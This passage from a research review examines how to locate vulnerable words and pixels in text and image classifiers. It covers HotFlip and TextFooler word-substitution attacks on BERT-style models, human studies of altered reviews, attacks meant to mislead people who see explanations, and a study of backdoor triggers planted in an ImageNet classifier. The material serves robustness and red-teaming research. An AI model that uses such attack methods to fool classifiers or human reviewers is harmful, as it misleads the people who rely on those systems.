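La Malfa and colleagues turn the lower bounds into a word map, in which a small bound marks a sensitive word. In a positive IMDB review, the map marked "many" as sensitive, which LIME did not, and replacing "many" with "worst" changed the label to negative. This confirms that changing the word in that position can flip the label, but "worst" adds a harsh judgement that the review did not contain, so the altered text may not be an adversarial example. They show one such map for sentiment and one for news, but do not score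 either. Yin and colleagues scored a related map, built from guaranteed linear bounds, on an LSTM for SST-2. Its sensitivity of 4.32 was almost identical to that of gradient-times-input (4.33) and much worse than that of the plain gradient (3.45).

The distance measure is the weak point when these methods are moved from images to text. GloVe can place "good" close to "bad" because both words appear in the same contexts, so even a small radius may contain an opposite opinion. Counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, as much as doubled the lower bounds for small embeddings but helped less with large ones.

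### Explanations that stay close to the data

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) starts from the idea that real inputs fill only a small part, called a manifold, of the space that a network accepts. Training does little to correct the network's gradient in directions that lead off the manifold, so those components largely keep their random starting values. They can be large, and following them leads to adversarial examples. Methods for images often use a second network to keep explanations close to realistic pictures, but this is harder for text, where moving a word's vector along a direction rarely produces another word.

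Their method leaves the words in place. It trains several copies of the classifier on the same data from different random starts and computes each word's gradient in every copy. It discards words with unusually long gradients and ranks the rest by how closely the gradient's direction agrees across copies, measured by average absolute cosine similarity. For two-layer networks, Melamed and Caruana prove that the off-manifold parts of two such gradients are almost uncorrelated, with a cosine similarity of order 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of off-manifold dimensions.

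Their classifier took 32,000 numbers as input for each IMDB review, 64 for each of 500 words. About 6,000 directions accounted for essentially all the variation among reviews, which leaves ℓ near 26,000 and 1/√ℓ at about 0.006. But the method compares single words, and two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in absolute value, so chance agreement is a much bigger problem for a word than for a whole review.

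The only IMDB result is an example from one negative review, with no score. Ranking words by gradient length selected mostly neutral ones, while the new method selected words in phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot".

These are sensible ways to find the influential parts of an input. When the aim is to find vulnerable parts, however, the filter may discard the evidence, because it removes the large, network-specific gradients that an attacker would follow. Networks trained for the same task shared few vulnerable pixels, so relying on agreement between copies could also hide real weak spots in the classifier being studied.

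### Words change in jumps

A gradient describes tiny changes, but replacing a word moves its embedding all the way to another word's. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) use the gradient to estimate the effect of this jump. They represent each word as a list with a 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b at position i then changes the classifier's loss J by approximately

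∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾.

In terms of embeddings, this is (e_b − e_a) · ∂J/∂eᵢ, the length of the jump multiplied by the slope in its direction. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible replacement. Testing every replacement directly would take about 200,000 runs for a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 10,000.

The formula correctly ranks "quietly" first in "The film was quietly moving", where gradient length ranked all the words equally. Its estimates equal the actual drops in the score because that classifier is linear.

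In a nonlinear classifier, the slope may change between the original word's embedding and the substitute's. Suppose a word's embedding is a single number e and the score is 0.5 − 2 × max(0, e − 0.3). The original word has e = 0, where the slope is zero, so a linear estimate from that slope predicts that no replacement will change the score. But a substitute with e = 0.8 lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5 and flips the label.

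Ebrahimi and colleagues limit such errors by recomputing the gradient after every replacement and keeping several candidate texts. This improves later estimates, but a poor first estimate can still exclude the right word. VaPGD takes several small steps for a similar reason. It would never leave the starting point in the single-word example, but in a full sentence, changes at other words might make the gradient nonzero again. Running the classifier on the top-ranked replacements would catch those that the formula overrated, but would not recover a word that it had ranked near the bottom.

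It is unclear how often this happens with sentiment classifiers. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network on SST, allowing only substitutes with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8. With one or two replacements, they found adversarial examples for 41 sentences, 2% of those the network had classified correctly. Either few acceptable replacements could flip a label, or the estimate missed some that could. Only an exhaustive test of the same substitutes would settle this. In two of the published examples, a stronger positive word replaced a milder one in a negative review, as when "terrific" replaced "good". Readers may dispute whether these changes preserve the meaning, but the vulnerable word is again one that opposes the predicted label.

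### Distant words can act together

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a search for vulnerable parts of an image can concentrate on compact patches. A 32 × 32 image has 961 positions for a 2 × 2 patch but 523,776 pairs of pixels. In text, a search limited to neighbouring words can miss words that determine the sentiment together. In "I would not, despite the lovely photography, call it good", the opinion depends on "not" and "good", which are seven words apart. A 200-word review has 199 pairs of neighbouring words but 19,900 pairs in all.

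Word pairs such as "not good" also make tests that remove words misleading. Suppose a classifier gives "not good" a score of −1, "good" alone a score of 1, and anything without "good" a score of zero. Removing "not" raises the score by 2, but removing both words raises it by only 1. A removal test would therefore rank "not" alone as a better explanation than the pair, even though the negative label depends on both words. Yin and colleagues show a similar case in which "not" and "hold" together make a sentence negative. Measured by removal, "hold" was less important than "will", but measured by sensitivity, both "not" and "hold" were important.

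Greedy-AS is the most developed remedy because it evaluates features in random groups, and the features in a group need not be adjacent. But Hsieh and colleagues compared it with Greedy only on images, so its benefit for negation has not been measured. It also has to run a separate attack for every group it samples. For short reviews with few substitutes, testing every pair is still more reliable.

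### Missing parts make unnatural inputs

LIME and SHAP share a weakness that Bastings and Filippova pointed out in occlusion. When part of an input is removed, the classifier may be reacting to how unnatural the result is, not to the loss of that part. Later researchers cite Feng and colleagues (2018) and Hase and colleagues (2021), among others, on this problem.

A recent example comes from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. An image classifier correctly recognised a brain tumour in a scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each label before and after features go missing:

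Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

where p_c is the frequency of label c on complete inputs and q_c its frequency on incomplete ones. If a classifier gives two labels equally often on complete inputs but in a ratio of 9 to 1 on incomplete ones, the bias is about 0.37. A value of zero means that the frequencies did not change.

Their remedy, MCal, adjusts the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. It replaces z, the list of raw scores for an incomplete input, with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the adjusted prediction matches the prediction for the complete input as often as possible. With two labels, it fits only six numbers. Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. On brain scans, it made LIME and SHAP better at finding features that preserve the prediction on their own. Fitting a separate correction for each share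 of missing features reduced the bias further on all three kinds of data.

MCal was not tested on sentiment, where its training target could be a problem. The target is always the original label, even when the missing word was the reason for that label. For example, a classifier should become less confident that "The film was quietly moving" is positive when "moving" is removed, but MCal learns to restore the positive label. Its correction is too simple to restore every label, but it may hide some of the missing word's influence, which the explanation should reveal.

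The filler value also affects tests of explanations. Hsieh and colleagues ran the deletion test on MNIST digits, replacing the top-ranked pixels with different shades. Lower scores on this test are better. SHAP used black as its reference.

| Shade that replaces the pixels | SHAP | Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 66 | 252 |
| 0.25 | 116 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 271 | 156 |
| 0.75 | 482 | 177 |
| White (1) | 648 | 224 |

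SHAP won easily when the test replaced pixels with SHAP's own reference shade, but lost with every other shade. If that shade is black, replacing a black pixel changes nothing, so neither SHAP nor the test can detect the pixel's importance. *F-Fidelity* (2024) presents a test of explanations that is designed to stay reliable on unnatural inputs. To check it, the researchers degraded an explanation method by known amounts, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. Their test recovered this ranking better than existing tests did on images, time series and text. However, it measures how faithfully an explanation reflects a prediction, not where an attack would succeed.

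When used to measure vulnerability, Robustness-S avoids the problem of filler values because it doesn't require removing any part of the input. The perturbed inputs may still be unnatural. Melamed and Caruana point out that adversarial perturbations also tend to lead away from the data. But those perturbations are relevant to vulnerability, provided that an attacker could really make them.

### Pixels, characters, word pieces and words

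A map also needs a unit of location, which for images may be a pixel, a square or a superpixel. This choice affected how well LIME compared with gradient methods. For text, the classifier often determines the unit. BERT and most later language models use a tokeniser, which splits less common words into pieces, each with its own embedding. If a word's two pieces score 0.3 and 0.4 and the neighbouring word, a single piece, scores 0.5, the split word ranks first when we add its scores and second when we average them.

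Robustness-S is a cleaner solution, because S can contain the numbers for all the pieces in a word. But a larger S gives the attacker more numbers to change. In a linear classifier, if every piece has an equally long gradient, a two-piece word needs an ℓ2 perturbation about 29% smaller than a one-piece word does, so it looks more vulnerable just because it is split into more pieces.

Ebrahimi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their main experiments, which attacked a news classifier that reads individual characters. Inserting a letter shifts all the later letters in the word, so they treated an insertion as N replacements and divided its estimated effect by √(2N), the length of the combined change. One could scale the scores of word pieces the same way. This would correct for the number of pieces, but not for the shift in every later position of the text when the tokeniser splits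 a substitute into more or fewer pieces than the original word.

A small edit can also greatly affect the larger unit that contains it. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "past" to "pas!t", the classifier's internal vector for the word moved so far that its closest neighbours became "pasturing" and "pasture". A map of words would highlight all of "pas!t", while a map of characters would highlight only the exclamation mark. Both would be correct, but a person would need the map of characters to see what to delete.

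## Studies with people: altered text and highlighted regions

Readers usually still saw the original sentiment in the reviews that Alzantot and colleagues altered, but studies of several attacks found larger changes. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combines automatic measures with human judgements, found that most attacks fool their target classifiers, but that the altered texts are often unnatural and do not properly preserve the original label.

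### How readers judge altered reviews

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about English texts of at most 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and MR. Nine attacks had altered some of these texts to fool DistilBERT. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts in mixed order, labelled their sentiment, rated their clarity and guessed whether a computer had altered them. Later, the questionnaire stated how many words had changed in a text, and participants picked that many words as their guess at which ones had changed. The table shows the results for five of the attacks.

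| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Altered words found, number known |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Faster version of Alzantot's attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

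Readers disagreed with the original label for 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the unaltered texts. The attacks therefore added about 17 percentage points of disagreement.

Readers chose the original label only slightly more often than chance for texts altered by BAE, but for TextFooler and three other attacks, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. When tests of detectors and correctors include BAE, as the one by Sabir and colleagues does, they treat the original label as correct, although many readers may no longer agree with it.

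Changing more words made readers more suspicious but did not affect how often they gave the original label. Capping the number of edits therefore makes an attack harder to notice but does not ensure that the sentiment stays the same. Readers also suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", compared with 26% of those they rated "very clear".

The effect of grammar is harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected altered texts with grammar errors less often than those without (44.6% versus 73.0%). This result is surprising, and it could come from a mix-up of the "yes" and "no" answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text followed the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors.

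Readers located altered words better than chance without any map. The attacks had altered up to 40% of the words, and the researchers spread the texts evenly over this range, except for two attacks that stopped at 20%. Picking words at random would therefore have found slightly less than a fifth of the altered ones, while readers found just over half. The system by Sabir and colleagues found a larger share in its own tests, but those tests used different texts and a different mix of attacks. It is unclear how much the system's suggestions would help a reader.

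### The same meaning or the same sentiment

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, set a stricter standard. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, an original text beside its altered version and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of at least 4. They collected ten answers for each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

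Morris and colleagues avoided asking judges whether two texts were "similar", because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words. Even with the clearer question they used instead, only about five of the ten judges typically chose the same answer.

In a separate test on MR sentences, judges suspected 57% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 19% of the originals. These rates are close to those in the later survey.

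TextFooler can change a text's meaning while keeping its sentiment. For example, it changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but could still pass for praise. In sentiment analysis, the correct label depends on the sentiment, so requiring the altered text to keep the same meaning excludes some valid adversarial examples. That stricter standard may still be appropriate in applications where people need to receive the author's exact message.

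### How removing substitutes changes the map

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning stayed the same. They asked people about pairs of words and raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold Yoo and colleagues used for "close neighbours". They also required a similarity of 0.98 between the vectors for the full original and altered texts, and added a grammar checker.

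| Result for BERT | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning score, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning score, stricter limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, stricter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Attack success, stricter limits without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The threshold for individual words accounts for most of the fall. The population search of Alzantot and colleagues used over 160 times as many queries but succeeded on only 12.0% of MR sentences under the same limits, so a weak search does not seem to be the main cause.

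A map of vulnerable words would also lose most of its entries under the stricter limits. Morris and colleagues show ten randomly chosen MR sentences. TextFooler changed the label of nine, but only one of those attacks still worked under the stricter limits. In that sentence, both attacks replaced the same word, "bits" in "some clever bits", TextFooler with "smithereens" and the stricter attack with "traits". In another sentence, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". This removes a criticism, so the classifier's new positive label may be correct, and "hardly" may not belong on the map.

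Removing substitutes can also add words to a map. In the review "The film was quietly moving", the linear classifier's score was 0.5, and replacing "quietly" with "softly" was the only single change that flipped the label. If readers reject "softly", the review has no vulnerable region left, because the two other substitutes together lower the score by only 0.3.

Now suppose "quietly" has a second substitute, "gently", with a weight of −0.15, and readers accept it. This substitution lowers the score by 0.35, which is not enough on its own. Changing "moving" to "touching" as well lowers the score by another 0.2, to −0.05. The minimal vulnerable region has grown from {quietly} to {quietly, moving}.

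Overly strict limits on substitutes can hide real weak spots. TextFooler's original limits allowed many changes of meaning, yet readers gave its altered texts the original label almost as often as they gave it to unaltered texts. A threshold of 0.9 may therefore reject many substitutes that keep the sentiment. Ideally, a map for a sentiment classifier would use substitutes whose sentiment readers have judged in the context of the review.

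### What the person gets to see

Readers in these surveys saw the text but not the classifier's label. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, set out how an attacker's task changes when a person sees more. With f(x) as the classifier's label, h(x) as the person's and y as the correct one, an ordinary attack aims for

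f(x) ≠ h(x) = y.

If a person sees only the input, the attack can work as long as they don't notice the alteration. If they also see the model's label, they can tell that it disagrees with their own judgment, so the attack can work only where they can't correct the error in time. One example is automated filtering of online content, where nobody can review every decision. The suspicion that readers reported is also less of an obstacle there.

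An attacker can also exploit a person's mistakes when the person sees the classifier's label. If the person has misjudged an input that the classifier got right, an attack can change the label to match the mistake. Vadillo and colleagues call this a human error confirmation attack and illustrate it with medical images.

If the person also sees an explanation, the attacker can try to make the explanation support the wrong label. An expert would notice a plainly wrong explanation, so Vadillo and colleagues suggest exploiting ambiguity and name sentiment analysis as a suitable task. For example, if a review calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", a map that highlights "watchable" could make a positive label look reasonable, although the review as a whole is negative. Vadillo and colleagues did not test these scenarios on people.

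The framework concerns an input that someone has already attacked. To find weak spots before an attack, a person needs the original input, its label and a map showing which parts are vulnerable rather than which are influential.

### Attribution maps in user studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Of these, 47 compared people who had maps with people who did not. The review's percentages imply that 26 of the 47 found a benefit, 14 found a disadvantage and 33 found no effect. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can report several outcomes. They are only a rough guide, since the review included studies of any quality and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis.

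These counts cover measured performance, such as accuracy and speed. Müller excluded ratings of trust and usability because people often like explanations that do not help them. Maps often increased people's stated trust in a classifier without improving the decisions they made with it. Automated scores for maps usually disagreed with the results of user studies, so they were not a reliable substitute.

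The maps helped more often when people had to judge the classifier, for instance by predicting its output, than when they had to classify the image themselves. In tasks about the classifier, the maps usually helped only when its prediction was wrong. This is mildly encouraging for finding faults, but predicting an error on an ordinary image differs from finding where a small change would cause one.

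People can also misread maps when judging what influenced a classifier. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used maps to judge whether a classifier relied more on a picture or on its caption. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) identifies one reason for such mistakes. Participants saw an image and a question about it, and predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Participants who also saw a map of the model's attention predicted no better than those who didn't. People expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but a model can attend to the right part and still answer wrongly. The paper therefore proposes a separate map of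 regions that lead to errors. This map gives a better hint of where the model is vulnerable than an attention map does, although a region that causes errors in unaltered images may not be the easiest to attack.

### Finding planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could identify faults that the researchers had planted in an ImageNet classifier. They trained it to give a wrong label whenever one of 12 triggers appeared. For example, a small picture of a smiley face made it label 95.8% of images "bullfrog", and a fork made it label 30.8% "cicada". Other triggers changed the style of the whole image.

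The researchers used nine methods to generate images that push the classifier towards each wrong label, without giving the methods any examples of the trigger. They then asked 1,000 people to choose the trigger from eight options based on these images. A separate group of 100 people saw the images from each method, and a further group saw the images from all nine.

The best methods did better than guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. Showing the images from all methods together gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the triggers based on style.

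Three of the four best methods came from research on adversarial attacks. Two adjust an image generator until its output, pasted into other images as a patch, makes the classifier give the wrong label. The third searches for natural images that the classifier represents similarly to these patches, then keeps those that most effectively cause misclassification.

This result shows that people can learn something about a classifier's weaknesses from attacks, but participants identified what the trigger looked like, not which regions of a particular image were vulnerable. Casper and colleagues also ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, but they scored the resulting maps without human participants, and most methods did not reliably outperform a simple edge detector. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because planting creates an unusually strong link between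 trigger and label, and people looking for real faults have no list of eight possible answers to choose from.

### A tool for editing adversarial reviews

Laughlin, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation*, built a tool that shows people something close to a map of vulnerable words. It first runs an automatic attack on a film review, based on the population search of Alzantot and colleagues. A person then repairs substitutions that read badly, with the help of three kinds of marking:

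- Darker text marks words whose replacement by their nearest neighbour in the embedding space moves the classifier's score towards the wrong label.
- A brighter background marks words with many close neighbours.
- Bluer text marks words that a language model considers unlikely in their context.

The first marking measures the effect of a real substitution instead of a deletion. In the five-word review, if "softly" were the nearest neighbour of "quietly", this marking would correctly make "quietly" the darkest word. But it tests only one substitute per word, so it can miss a more damaging substitute further away. The tool also has to recompute the scores after every edit, because changing one word can alter the effect of the others.

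In the paper's example, the attack has replaced "awful" with "abysmal" and "disappointment" with "surprise" in a negative review. The user looks for better substitutes, but these weaken the attack. The first two markings then lead the user to a weak spot, the word "movie", which has many neighbours and a strong effect on the score even though the review's opinion does not depend on it.

Laughlin and colleagues present this as a use case and report no user study, so they did not measure how much the markings help or whether people like them. They planned to have people rate the quality of texts with and without human editing. That would show whether editing improves the texts, but not whether the markings help people find vulnerable words.

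None of these studies tests hints about vulnerability in both images and sentiment analysis. Müller's literature review leaves out text, and its search dates from February 2024. A direct test could show one group the plain input, a second an attribution map and a third a vulnerability map, then ask everyone to pick the word or pixel whose change would flip the label. The correct answers could come from exhaustive tests of short reviews and from single-pixel searches on small images, though the pixel searches might miss some.
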